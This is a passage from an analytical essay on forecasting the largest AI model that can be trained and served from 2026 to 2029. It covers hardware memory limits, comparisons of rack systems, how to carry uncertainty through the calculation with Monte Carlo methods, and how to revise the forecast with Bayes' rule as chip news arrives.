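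Memory capacity also matters less for this forecast than bandwidth and the number of packages in a rack. Nvidia announced 1 TB per Rubin Ultra package and Nesov assumes about three-quarters of that, but both figures give the same ceiling on model size. Taller stacks hold more but take longer to read, so a pipeline of three racks with more memory replaces one of four racks with less.

Number format is a more serious uncertainty. In FP8 the 2028 ceiling would be 221 trillion parameters, slightly below the 240 trillion that Nesov forecasts. Developers already use 4-bit weights widely, though rarely for the whole model. Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, stores its experts in 4 bits and everything else in 16, so it takes up roughly 550 to 600 GB instead of the 500 GB it would need entirely in 4-bit. A correction of 10 to 20% would not change the 2028 result, but switching to FP8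 would, and a developer might do that if 4-bit weights made its largest model noticeably worse.

The target speed is a commercial choice, and the ceiling on model size depends heavily on it. A reasoning model may write 50,000 tokens to finish an answer, which takes over ten minutes at 80 tokens per second and over twenty at 40. Some users will wait that long for a better answer, but a programmer watching the model work may not. The threefold gain from speculative decoding is also uncertain, because it depends on how predictable the text is.

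A benchmark of Rubin shows how much token speed can matter. According to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*, a second-hand summary, SemiAnalysis found that Rubin racks would earn 39% more revenue per gigawatt than the best GB300 setup. But at 170 tokens per second, Rubin's total throughput for a given cost was up to 67 times higher. Nesov's formula may explain why. If speculative decoding gives a threefold gain, each pass at that speed must finish within 17.6 ms, which is enough time for Rubin to read all of its memory but for the GB300 to read less than half of its own.

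The choice of rack could also reverse the 2028 result. James reports that Kyber has slipped to 2028, though Tu says Nvidia denies this. If companies had to serve on Rubin Ultra in today's 72-package racks, the ceiling would be 221 trillion, only 8% below Nesov's forecast. A late Kyber rack would therefore hardly change the size of the 2028 model, as long as the package itself arrives with four dies and enough memory. A smaller package would reduce the model's size more.

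The largest model that can be served in 2029 depends more on the links between racks than on the Feynman chip. If each die has two memory stacks, as Nesov assumes, a single Kyber rack of Feynman chips would hold 74 TB, and a pipeline of three could serve a model of at most 221 trillion parameters. That is half of what he expects from Rubin Ultra. With four stacks per die, Feynman would match Rubin Ultra. His ceiling of 1,700 trillion comes from joining eight racks into one scale-up system, so a forecast conditional on "Feynman shipping" should be conditional on that system instead.

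### Spreading experts across systems

Nesov also assumes that each layer's experts stay within one scale-up system. A pipeline sends a token's data from one system to the next only once per stage. If each layer's experts were split across systems, the data would have to travel to the chosen experts and back at every layer.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, shows that this is possible. In FP8, its weights alone exceed the 640 GB of HBM in an eight-chip H800 server. DeepSeek spreads each layer's experts across many servers, a method called wide expert parallelism. Each layer has 256 of these experts and uses eight for each token. To limit traffic, DeepSeek restricts each token to experts on at most four servers, at least during training. If the same method worked for much larger models, the size of one scale-up system would no longer limit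 how many parameters a company could serve.

Nesov accepts that this is a real possibility but doubts that it would keep the largest models fast. Each layer needs two exchanges, one to send the data out and one to bring the results back, so any delay in the network between racks counts twice per layer. In an illustrative model with 100 layers, exchanges of 20 microseconds would add 4 ms to each pass, which is tolerable. Exchanges of 100 microseconds would add 20 ms, more than half of the 37.5 ms available. Models with more active parameters also send more data per token, and Nesov expects 7.9 trillion active parameters in 2028, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion.

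He also thinks developers would gain little from it. His models are already at 30x sparsity by 2028, and adding more experts that each token rarely uses would improve quality too little to justify slower or more expensive answers.

Published tests support keeping experts inside a rack. In its own tests on a GB200 rack, NVIDIA found that spreading experts across 32 GPUs instead of eight raised output per GPU by up to 1.8 times, at 100 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis' *Wide expert parallelism* reports a 3.1-fold gain in peak throughput for the model Kimi K2.5 when it moved from B200s to a GB200 rack. It warns that on a slower network between systems, the traffic between experts can become the bottleneck and cancel the benefit. A large scale-up system helped in these tests, but they don't show how a model of hundreds of trillions of parameters would run across dozens of racks.

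The assumption probably holds for a fast service in the next few years. It is weaker for work where speed matters less, such as overnight jobs or generating training data, and a faster network between racks would weaken it further.

### Why the ceiling is soft

A model larger than Nesov's ceiling would still work, but more slowly. Five Rubin Ultra racks would hold 553 trillion parameters and allow 77 tokens per second, and few users would notice the difference from the 80-token target. If Nesov had used only the faster of his two bandwidth estimates for Rubin Ultra, *T* would be below 12 ms and five racks would meet the target.

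This matters for the 650-trillion-parameter model of 2029, which Nesov's rule excludes from Rubin Ultra. Six Rubin Ultra racks could hold it and generate up to 66 tokens per second. If Feynman is late, a company could release the model on Rubin Ultra at a somewhat lower speed, or make it a third smaller to keep the speed up.

GPT-4 may have exceeded the ceiling of its time. It is rumored to have 1.8 trillion parameters, while two H100 servers have a ceiling of 1.3 trillion even in FP4. Nesov points out that long reasoning was not yet a concern in 2023, so slow generation mattered less to developers.

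Real systems are also slower than the formula predicts, because it counts only the time spent reading memory at the rated speed. Networks and arithmetic add delays that operators can't fully hide, and Nesov expects his 80 tokens per second to be more like 60 in practice. If the real bandwidth of Rubin racks is even 1% below Nvidia's figure, the formula allows three racks instead of four, and the ceiling drops from 83 to 62 trillion parameters.

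Developers may also stay well below the ceiling. Nesov expects them to approach it because the cost of serving depends mostly on active parameters and the key-value cache, so extra total parameters add little cost until they slow the model down. His readers pointed to Chinese developers whose newer, smaller models nearly match their older, larger ones. Nesov replied that small models will continue to exist alongside very large ones. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help a forecaster estimate how large the largest will be.

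### Other vendors' systems

The yearly table includes only Nvidia systems. The largest model that anyone can serve depends on the best system any vendor delivers in quantity, so a forecast should repeat the calculation for Google and AMD.

*Musings on reported cost of compute Oct 2025* (2025) gives 49 TB of HBM for a 256-chip pod of Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU, compared with 14 to 20 TB for a Blackwell rack. Google also links Ironwood chips in much larger groups. Hacker News commenter m4r1k quotes The Next Platform's figure of 1.77 PB of HBM for 9,216 chips. Each chip has 192 GB of HBM, and Google rates its bandwidth at about 7.4 TB/s, so *T* is 26 ms.

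AMD's Helios rack has 31 TB of HBM and 1.67 PB/s of bandwidth, according to Hardwareluxx. The table applies Nesov's formula to the current figures, in FP4 and at 80 tokens per second.

| System | HBM | *T* | Systems in pipeline | Ceiling, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 20 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 20 |
| Nvidia Rubin rack | 20.7 TB | 15 ms | 4 | 83 |
| AMD Helios rack | 31 TB | 18.5 ms | 3 | 93 |
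| Google Ironwood, 256 chips | 49 TB | 26 ms | 1 | 49 |
| Google Ironwood, 9,216 chips | 1,770 TB | 26 ms | 1 | 1,770, on paper |

Helios has 50% more memory than the Rubin rack, but the largest model it can serve is only 12% larger because its memory takes longer to read. The ranking is also sensitive to the target speed. Two of Google's smallest pods, with 256 Ironwood chips each, would hold 98 trillion parameters at 77 tokens per second, so lowering the target from 80 to 75 would move that pod from last to first among the three newest systems. A forecaster should treat these three as roughly equal.

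The last row needs more caution. Every GPU in an Nvidia rack can reach every other at full speed through the rack's switches, while a TPU connects directly only to its neighbors, so data for a distant chip has to pass through others. This makes it less efficient to send tokens to experts all over a large pod. Nesov thinks the practical limit for TPUs may be well below 100 trillion parameters if a company wants to serve the model as efficiently as a 6-trillion-parameter one. Comparing 9,216 TPUs with one rack of 72 GPUs is also misleading, because 86 Rubin racks would have the same amount of memory and Google's advantage lies in how it connects the chips.

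Google's larger pods could still have mattered for models in 2026. A model of 30 trillion parameters, the size Nesov's method gives at 30x sparsity, would have been too large for Blackwell racks but would have fit in one 256-chip pod. So Google and Anthropic could have moved to sparser models before companies that depend on Nvidia did. A late Kyber rack could also affect them less. About 1,250 linked Ironwood chips would have enough memory for a model of 240 trillion parameters, and could serve it if the traffic between experts didn't slow it too much.

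*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes a growing group of outside TPU customers and predicts that Anthropic will use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029. Observer reports that TPU sales contributed to Google Cloud's 103% revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026. The paper also covers a newer chip, TPUv8i, which should replace Ironwood in forecasts for later years.

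It is still unclear whether AMD can deliver Helios racks in volume, and a data sheet doesn't show how many racks an AI company has running. Nvidia is already producing Rubin in volume. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* quotes Nvidia executive Ian Buck as giving a rate of more than 1,000 racks a month, which would be enough for 250 four-rack pipelines a month across all customers.

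Nvidia is also moving part of inference off its GPUs. MarketBeat reports that the company is shipping its first production racks of Groq chips. Nvidia has also agreed with Cerebras, another chip maker, to have GPUs process the prompt while Cerebras hardware handles other parts of inference. In such systems, *T* and the memory capacity must be those of the chips that hold the weights while the model writes its output. Groq's racks have too little memory to raise the limit on model size.

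The largest model a company can serve depends on the systems it can use, and may be far smaller than the largest the industry can serve. Nesov, in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, imagines that xAI and OpenAI had each finished training a model of about 6 trillion parameters by January 2026. xAI would have had enough 72-package racks to serve it to all its users. OpenAI, with many more users, would have had to limit use or raise prices. Older hardware also stays in use. Observer reports that customers have agreed to pay up to twice the original rate to keep renting Hopper chips. Much of the industry's capacity therefore still can't efficiently serve a model of more than about a trillion parameters.

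The first very large model may therefore come from a company with few users or a small group of paying customers. Nesov says that a meaningful part of a new system's capacity usually comes online several months to a year before the rest. Because AI companies' total capacity is growing quickly, that early part can match most of the previous generation's capacity. A forecast of the largest model anyone offers can use this earlier date, but a forecast of the model most people use should use the date when the new racks make up a large share of the company's fleet.

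## Carrying the uncertainty through the calculation

Nesov's figure of 650 trillion parameters for 2029 is a single estimate calculated from about ten inputs, most of them guesses. To get a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, a forecaster has to give each input a range and then calculate the combined effect of those ranges on the result.

### Multiplying uncertain numbers

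Training compute is a product of five inputs. Forecasters are usually unsure of such inputs by a factor and not by a fixed amount, so that 5 GW might turn out to be 3 or 8. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, suits this kind of uncertainty. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and if the inputs are independent, the variances of their logarithms add:

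σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. The "one-standard-deviation factor", e^σ, is easier to think about. If it is 1.6, there is a 68% chance that the true value lies within a factor of 1.6 of the median, and σ is ln 1.6, or 0.47.

The table applies this to the 2029 training run. The medians are Nesov's, and the factors are illustrative. Rubin's FP8 speed is public, so its factor mainly allows for a run that includes some slower Blackwell chips or does part of its arithmetic in BF16.

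| Input | Median | One-standard-deviation factor | σ² | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 5 GW | 1.6 | 0.221 | 54% |
| Dies per gigawatt | 580,000 | 1.15 | 0.020 | 5% |
| FLOP/s per die | 8.75 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 | 0.069 | 17% |
| Utilization | 40% | 1.2 | 0.033 | 8% |
| Duration | Three months | 1.3 | 0.069 | 17% |
| Training compute | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.9 | 0.411 | 100% |

With σ at 0.64, moving 1.28 standard deviations down or up divides or multiplies the median by 2.3, so the 80% interval runs from 3.5 × 10²⁸ to 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

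A common mistake is to multiply the five low values together for the bottom of the range and the five high values for the top. With each input at the end of its own 80% interval, that gives a factor of 5.4 each way, from 1.5 × 10²⁸ to 4.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The top is then 29 times the bottom instead of five times, which makes the range a 99% interval. If the inputs are independent, a low value for one is usually offset by a high value for another, and all five will fall in their lowest tenth only once in 100,000 cases.

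### Inputs that move together

The five inputs are not fully independent. Faster dies tend to draw more power, so fewer of them fit in a gigawatt. For two inputs *X* and *Y*, the variance of the logarithm of their product is

σ² = σ_X² + σ_Y² + 2ρσ_Xσ_Y,

where ρ is the correlation between their logarithms and ρσ_Xσ_Y is their covariance. A negative correlation narrows the range and a positive one widens it.

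Suppose the correlation between dies per gigawatt and FLOP/s per die is −0.7. The covariance term is then 2 × (−0.7) × 0.14 × 0.26, or −0.051, and the total variance falls from 0.411 to 0.360. The 80% interval narrows from a factor of 2.3 to a factor of 2.2 on either side of the median, and now runs from 3.7 × 10²⁸ to 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The change is small because neither input contributed much to the total variance. A forecaster could also avoid having to estimate the correlation by using FLOP/s per gigawatt as a single input.

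Correlation matters more when both inputs are very uncertain, as power and duration are. A company that gets less power than it planned may train for longer, which would make the correlation negative. But a company with plenty of money and confidence might buy more power and commit to a longer run, which would make it positive. In the worked example, a correlation of −0.5 narrows the interval to a factor of 1.9, and one of +0.5 widens it to 2.4.

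Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits on training used a Gaussian copula to model the correlations between nine pairs of inputs. This method lets a forecaster choose a distribution for each input separately and then set the correlations between them. For example, the study gives growth in US data-center power and growth in GPU production a correlation of 0.5, because investors who pay for one will probably pay for the other.

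Two of the correlations appear to have the wrong sign. The study lists a correlation of +0.5 between the length of training runs and the growth of data-center power, on the grounds that companies will train for longer if power is scarce. That reasoning implies a negative correlation. The correlation between run length and GPU production has the same problem. If the model used the signs as published, its ranges for what power and chips allow are somewhat too wide.

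### From compute to parameters

The method also works for formulas with exponents, where an input raised to the power *a* contributes *a*²σ² to the variance. When data is scarce, active parameters grow with training compute to the power ¾, so compute's variance of 0.360 contributes only 0.203. The table adds illustrative factors for the other inputs to total model size.

| Input | Exponent | One-standard-deviation factor | Contribution to variance | Share of total |
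|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | ¾ | 1.8 | 0.203 | 41% |
| Sparsity | 1 | 1.5 | 0.164 | 33% |
| Unique tokens | −½ | 2 | 0.120 | 24% |
| Best ratio of tokens to parameters | −¼ | 1.5 | 0.010 | 2% |
| Total parameters | | 2.0 | 0.497 | 100% |

The 80% interval for the size of the model that training compute would support is therefore about 260 trillion to 1,600 trillion parameters. Power accounts for more than half of the uncertainty about training compute but only a quarter of the uncertainty about model size, slightly less than sparsity does. So the input most worth researching depends on whether the forecast is for training compute or model size.

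### Where the simple formula fails

Adding variances works for products, but calculating the largest model a company can serve also involves rounding, taking the smaller of two limits, and allowing for hardware that may never arrive.

Rounding makes the parameter ceiling jump because a pipeline contains a whole number of racks. If a GB200 rack takes 24 ms to read its memory, two racks can serve a model at 80 tokens per second. If it takes 25.1 ms, about 5% longer, only one can, and the ceiling drops from 27 trillion parameters to 14 trillion. If the read time has a median of 24 ms and a standard deviation of 5%, there is a 79% chance that the ceiling is 27 trillion and a 21% chance that it is 14 trillion, but no chance that it is the average of about 25 trillion.

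The jumps arise partly because the calculation fixes the target at exactly 80 tokens per second, which no company is bound to. Treating the target as uncertain too is more realistic than smoothing the answer by hand.

Taking the smaller of two uncertain limits lowers the answer. In any single outcome, the smaller value never exceeds either limit, so its average can't exceed the lower of the two averages. In Nesov's figures for 2028, training compute supports a model with 240 trillion parameters, and Rubin Ultra racks can serve one with 442 trillion. Suppose, for illustration, that these are medians of independent lognormal distributions with one-standard-deviation factors of 2 and 1.5. The table compares training compute alone with the smaller of the two limits, in trillions of parameters.

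| | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by training compute | 99 | 240 | 305 | 583 |
| Smaller of the two limits | 99 | 229 | 252 | 436 |

The serving limit barely changes the median but lowers the upper end by a quarter. It is the binding constraint in 22% of cases, although comparing the two medians would suggest that training compute is always the binding one.

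The effect grows with the number of limits. If four independent limits each had a median of 10²⁹ FLOP and an uncertainty of a factor of 2, the median of the smallest would be 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Positive correlation between the limits reduces the effect, and perfect correlation would remove it. When a company can choose between two options, the forecaster should take the larger value instead of the smaller. Epoch AI's 2024 study first takes the smaller of the runs allowed by power and by the network links between sites, then takes the larger of that result and the run a single campus could support.

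Because hardware may arrive late or be canceled, the forecast's probability distribution has several separate peaks. The serving ceiling for 2029 depends on which system companies have in large numbers. The first probability below comes from the illustrative arrival branches for eight linked Kyber racks, and the other two are new illustrative figures.

| Best serving system in quantity by the end of 2029 | Probability | Ceiling at 80 tokens per second |
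|---|---|---|
| Eight linked Kyber racks with Feynman | 15% | 1,700 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber racks | 55% | 442 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra in 72-package racks | 30% | 221 trillion |

The average ceiling, 564 trillion, is far from all three possibilities. A lognormal distribution centered on that average would put most of its probability between the peaks.

### Running a Monte Carlo simulation

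Monte Carlo simulation handles all of these problems. The forecaster has a computer draw a random value for every input, calculate the answer, and repeat the process thousands of times. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide from the international committee that sets rules for reporting measurement uncertainty, standardizes the method for any number of inputs and one output. For a model-size forecast, each trial could go as follows:

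1. Draw the arrival branch for each system. This determines which hardware exists in the trial.
2. Draw the specifications of that hardware, using a distribution that fits the branch. A chip that ships on time may have done so with slower memory, so the on-time branch may need lower figures.
3. Draw any shared causes, such as investment in AI or a shortage of HBM, and then the inputs that depend on them, such as the size of the fleet and the number of memory stacks per package.
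4. Draw the company's choices, including the share of the fleet it uses for one run, the length of the run, the sparsity of the model and the speed at which it wants to serve users.
5. Calculate training compute and the model size it supports. Check in each trial whether data is short, because the formula changes if it isn't.
6. Calculate the memory-read time, round the number of systems in the pipeline down, and calculate the serving ceiling.
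7. Record the smaller of the two sizes and which limit set it.

The order of the first two steps matters because if the forecaster drew Feynman's specifications first and averaged them with Rubin Ultra's, the trial would contain a machine that nobody plans to build. The forecaster also has to round the read time within each trial, because rounding the median instead would hide the jumps.

Ten thousand trials are enough for most purposes. If the true probability of an event is 22%, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points because of random sampling. A million trials would reduce that error to 0.04 points but would not correct a bad guess about power or sparsity.

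The guide, which also appeared as ISO's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2008), allows two kinds of interval. A symmetric interval leaves equal probability above and below it, while the shortest interval is the narrowest that contains the stated probability. For the reworked training run, the symmetric 80% interval is 3.7 × 10²⁸ to 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the shortest is about 2.3 × 10²⁸ to 1.4 × 10²⁹. The symmetric interval is easier to use because the reader knows there is a 10% chance of an outcome above it. If the distribution has several peaks, the forecaster should also publish the probability of each peak.

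### A probability instead of yes or no

Nesov's method gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a company could train and serve a model of a given size, while a simulation gives the share of trials in which it could. The next table shows this share for 2029, using the illustrative distribution of total parameters and the three serving systems. Each ceiling has a one-standard-deviation factor of 1.35, and the table leaves out the rounding. The two limits are independent here, so their probabilities can be multiplied.

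| Model of at least | Training compute allows it | Serving system allows it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 trillion parameters | 95% | 89% | 84% |
| 300 trillion | 86% | 69% | 60% |
| 500 trillion | 65% | 34% | 22% |
| 650 trillion | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 1,000 trillion | 27% | 15% | 4% |

The median of the combined forecast is about 340 trillion parameters, with an 80% interval of 180 trillion to 650 trillion. Nesov's figure is at the upper end of the interval, even though his value is the median for every input to the training calculation. Most of the gap between his figure and the median arises because eight linked Kyber racks are unlikely to be available in time.

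The result applies only to models served at 80 tokens per second. If companies accept 40, the probability for a 500-trillion-parameter model rises from 22% to 57%, because longer pipelines of Rubin Ultra racks become usable.

### Finding the input that matters most

For a simple product, the shares of variance show which input matters most. In a simulation, a forecaster can test an input by fixing it at a low value and then a high one, letting the others vary, and seeing how much the answer changes. The table shows how the 22% probability of a model with at least 500 trillion parameters changes under this test. In the sparsity, power and data rows, the low and high values are the ends of each input's 80% interval.

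| Input | Less favorable case | More favorable case |
|---|---|---|
| Eight linked Kyber racks | 14% if certainly unavailable | 65% if certainly available |
| Target speed | 22% at 80 tokens per second | 57% at 40 |
| Sparsity | 11% at 18x | 31% at 50x |
| Power for the training run | 13% at 2.7 GW | 30% at 9.1 GW |
| Unique text | 13% with 490 trillion tokens | 30% with 82 trillion |

(Less text leads to a larger model because of Nesov's rule for splitting a data shortfall. A larger model trained on less text isn't necessarily a better one.)

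On these numbers, a forecaster would learn more from news about optical links between racks than from a better estimate of the company's power supply. Hardware research won't settle the target speed, but the forecasting question can specify how fast the model must run.

Changing one input at a time can hide interactions. Power looks unimportant in the table because the serving system often sets the limit, in which case extra training compute makes no difference. If eight linked racks were certain to be available, the same change in power would move the probability from 38% to 88%. The test is therefore worth repeating within each arrival branch.

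### Two published forecasts of model counts

Two forecasts from 2025 show how researchers handle these problems. Both estimate how many AI models will exceed certain amounts of training compute.

Kumar and Manning start from total AI compute, assume how much of it goes into training, and divide that among models of different sizes. They use data from 2017 to 2023, simulate 2024 to 2028, and count the models above each threshold. Their 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

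They also count models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new ones a year. This count is less sensitive to compute growth because, if compute grows faster than expected, the largest run and those just behind it all grow, and their ratios change little.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses six inputs. Investment, training time and hardware price-performance determine the size of the largest training run each year. The historical distribution of compute across models, adjusted for how many models come close to the largest run, determines the sizes of the others. The sixth input is the number of notable models released each year, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, state of the art or historically important.

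Three of these inputs define the scenarios.

| 2030 value | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over 10% of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Result: models above 10²⁶ FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The other three inputs vary randomly within each scenario and produce its 80% interval. For example, utilization ranges from 20% to 60%, and the median training time starts at 100 days and grows by about 13% a year.

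The 80% interval around the median scenario therefore has an 80% chance of containing the outcome only if investment and both model counts follow the median path, which nobody expects them to do exactly. The range from 61 to 528 has no stated probability. Each outer scenario combines three low values or three high values, much like multiplying all the low inputs together in the training example. Epoch AI acknowledges that the conservative combination is plausible but not necessarily likely. To get a single interval, a forecaster would have to assign probability distributions to investment and the model counts, specify how strongly they move together, and draw values for them in every trial.

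Epoch AI also ran a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time. In the first years, the number of models near the largest run has a large effect on the count of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2030 it has little effect, because the largest runs are far above that threshold. The distribution of compute across models matters throughout, and using the pattern from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the count by up to a factor of two. Hardware efficiency and training time matter least. Epoch AI attributes this to its uncertainty about investment, which it says spans a factor of about 300 in 2030, but the scenario values of $30 billion and $1 trillion differ only by a factor of 33.

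Hardware did limit the forecast through its power use. When Epoch AI added up the power needed for all the predicted training runs in 2030, the total was too high in two scenarios. It therefore cut investment in the largest run by about a third in the median scenario, to $200 billion, and by about half in the aggressive one, to $1 trillion. The aggressive scenario still needs about 700 GW, about as much as the highest outside projection of power for all AI. A simulation could apply the power limit in every trial, which would cut off the impossible cases without lowering the others.

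The two forecasts don't agree well on the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's median is 80 models by 2028 and 235 by 2030. If those dates mean the start of each year, as they do elsewhere in its report, interpolating gives roughly 140 to 160 models by the end of 2028. That is close to or above the top of Kumar and Manning's interval of 45 to 148, even though Epoch AI counts only notable models. Kumar and Manning's interval is probably too narrow, or the two groups' assumptions about growth differ by more than either interval allows for.

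### What the intervals leave out

The 80% intervals leave out two of the largest uncertainties, both about what to count. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3, while a regulator might count both. Epoch also estimates that, at thresholds 100 to 1,000 times below the largest run, there could be four times as many models in total as notable ones. In its median scenario, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP falls in that range by 2028.

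The historical counts are uncertain too. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP, partly from benchmark scores, and the count doesn't include secret models.

Laws could also change the outcome. The European Commission's AI Office can move the EU threshold up or down, as Kumar and Manning point out, and developers might keep a model just below a threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. Epoch AI's forecast doesn't account for regulation affecting the number of models, or for wars and natural disasters. Epoch AI's report on AI in 2030 lists other events that could break the trends, including a change in investor sentiment, a shortage of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research. Its investment scenarios partly cover investor sentiment and shortages, but only as separate cases without probabilities.

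Better data can reduce some of the uncertainty. Kumar and Manning had to assume how companies divide their compute between training models and running them. A new version of the forecast could use Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers instead.

Backtests, or hindcasts, can also help. Using data up to 2022, Epoch AI's method missed the number of new models in 2024 by an average of five across four thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5 models. These errors are small, but the test extrapolated training compute directly instead of building it up from investment and hardware. It also measured the error of the central forecast, not how often outcomes fell inside the 80% intervals, so it doesn't show whether those intervals are wide enough.

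A forecaster can allow for unknown events by adding a branch in which the model is wrong. Suppose that in 10% of trials the logarithm of training compute has twice its usual standard deviation. For the 2029 run, the 80% interval widens only from a factor of 2.2 to a factor of 2.3, but the 98% interval widens from a factor of 4.0 to a factor of 5.4. The extra branch therefore matters most to readers planning for extreme outcomes, such as a regulator asking how large a training run could be.

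## Revising and scoring the forecast

Most news about chips should change one input of a forecast or none at all. When a report appears, the forecaster can work through five steps:

1. Find the entry in the specification ledger, or the arrival date, that the news concerns.
2. Trace the news to whoever first observed it, and judge how much likelier that source would be to report it if it were true than if it were false.
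3. Change that input and no other.
4. Rerun only the calculations that use it.
5. Record the date, the old value, the new value and the reason.

| What changed | Rerun | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity or bandwidth of a serving chip | Memory-read time, length of the pipeline, serving ceiling | Training compute |
| FP8 speed or power of a training chip | Training compute and the model size it supports | Serving ceiling |
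| Arrival date of a rack | Arrival branches, serving ceiling for the years affected | Chip specifications |
| Product name | Nothing | Everything |

The forecaster should record Nvidia's September cut to Rubin's memory bandwidth in the first row, even though it left the serving ceiling unchanged, because another small cut would lower the ceiling.

The second step matters most for rumors, such as the one 聯合新聞網 relayed that Rubin's volume ramp has slipped into 2027. Analysts quoted there thought server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta could still deliver in quantity. Nvidia's guidance is evidence against a long delay. Observer reports that the company expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the next quarter as Rubin shipments grow, and it would have little reason to forecast that if it expected shipments to stall. A forecaster might therefore slightly lower the number of Rubin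 racks expected by mid-2027 and leave the start date unchanged.

### New names and new hardware

Before changing a specification, the forecaster should check whether the number of racks, packages or dies, or the amount of memory, has changed. If none of these has, only the name is new, as with the Rubin rack that Nvidia first called NVL144 and now sells as NVL72.

A product can also change while its name stays the same. NVL576 did, and Rubin Ultra may have too. James reported a switch to two dies in July, but in November Tom's Hardware still described Rubin Ultra as a four-die GPU, so the ledger should include both versions.

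### Working through the Kyber report

SemiAnalysis' July report that the Kyber rack had slipped to 2028 is about an arrival date. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster had given a 60% probability that AI companies would have enough Kyber racks to serve their users in 2028, and that SemiAnalysis was four times as likely to publish such a report if the rack was late as if it was on time.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds. The odds of timely volume were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Dividing by four gives odds of 0.375, which convert to a probability of 0.375 ÷ 1.375, or 27%. The result depends on how much the forecaster trusts the source. A factor of two instead of four would give 43%, and a factor of ten would give 13%.

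The next step is to recalculate the 2028 serving ceiling for the racks that companies might have instead. The table gives the ceiling in trillions of parameters, using Nesov's formula with four racks in a pipeline. The first and last rows are his figures, and the others are calculated from them. The two-die rows assume that halving the number of dies also halves the memory.

| Best system in volume in 2028 | Serving ceiling | Supported by training compute | Binding constraint |
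|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin Ultra in Kyber racks | 442 | 240 | Training compute |
| Rubin Ultra in 72-package Oberon racks | 221 | 240 | Serving system |
| Two-die Rubin Ultra in Kyber racks | 221 | 240 | Serving system |
| Two-die Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks | 110 | 240 | Serving system |
| Ordinary Rubin in Oberon racks | 83 | 240 | Serving system |

If four-die Rubin Ultra isn't available in Kyber racks, the serving system, rather than training compute, limits model size. This hardly matters if the four-die packages are available in Oberon racks, but it would make a real difference if the developer had to use ordinary Rubin racks. To stay under 83 trillion parameters, the developer would then have to lower sparsity from 30x to roughly 9x.

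A large change in one probability can have a small effect on the final estimate. Suppose that, if Kyber is late, there is a two-in-three chance that companies have enough four-die Rubin Ultra packages in Oberon racks, and that they use ordinary Rubin if they don't. If the probability that companies can serve the full 240-trillion-parameter model at the target speed falls from 60% to 27%, and every other input stays fixed, the average model size falls from 214 to 193 trillion parameters, or by 10%. The change therefore matters much more to someone asking whether companies can serve the full model than to someone asking about the average size.

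Most of the other calculations don't need to change. Nesov's 2028 model trains on Blackwell, so its training compute doesn't depend on Kyber. His 2030 model depends on Kyber indirectly. He assumes companies can spare 7 GW of Rubin to train it because Kyber racks and Feynman systems will be serving the largest models by then. If Kyber is late, companies may need some of that Rubin capacity to serve users.

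The forecaster then keeps a revision log. The likelihood ratios below are again illustrative.

| Date | Evidence | Times likelier if Kyber is late | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2026 | SemiAnalysis' thread | 4 | 60% | 27% |
| 6–7 July 2026 | Articles repeating the thread | 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 6 July 2026 | Nvidia's statement that its roadmap is intact | 0.83 | 27% | 31% |
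| December 2026 | No date for the rack from Nvidia since July | 1.5 | 31% | 23% |

Nvidia's denial is weak evidence because the company would probably have made the same statement either way. Its silence about the rack's date is slightly stronger evidence. Tu's supply-chain sources were talking about the chip roadmap, so their view belongs in a different row of the ledger.

The second row of the log prevents the most common error, which is counting several reports from one source as independent evidence. Five articles on the Kyber delay all rely on SemiAnalysis. James cites the firm's thread directly, while TechNews' *SemiAnalysis 再爆 Kyber 延後，輝達否認* (2026) cites CNBC, which cites SemiAnalysis. The other three are The News International's article, MPAK's *Nvidia пришлось отложить проект самой мощной стойки ускорителей Rubin Ultra* (2026) and ServerNews' *NVIDIA откладывает выпуск стоек Kyber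 на год и отказывается от архитектуры NVL72×2* (2026). A forecaster who treated the five as independent would divide the odds by four five times, lowering the probability of timely volume from 60% to 0.15%. Small differences between the articles can make them look independent. For example, ServerNews changed SemiAnalysis' "more than 12 months" to "about a year", but it had no separate evidence of a delay.

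Nesov doesn't appear to have revised his estimate. His post still assumes Rubin Ultra in Kyber racks for 2028 and uses the old figure for Rubin's memory bandwidth. A commenter asked him whether the delay would leave OpenAI unable to match Anthropic's and Google's largest models until Feynman arrives.

### How Nesov's estimates changed

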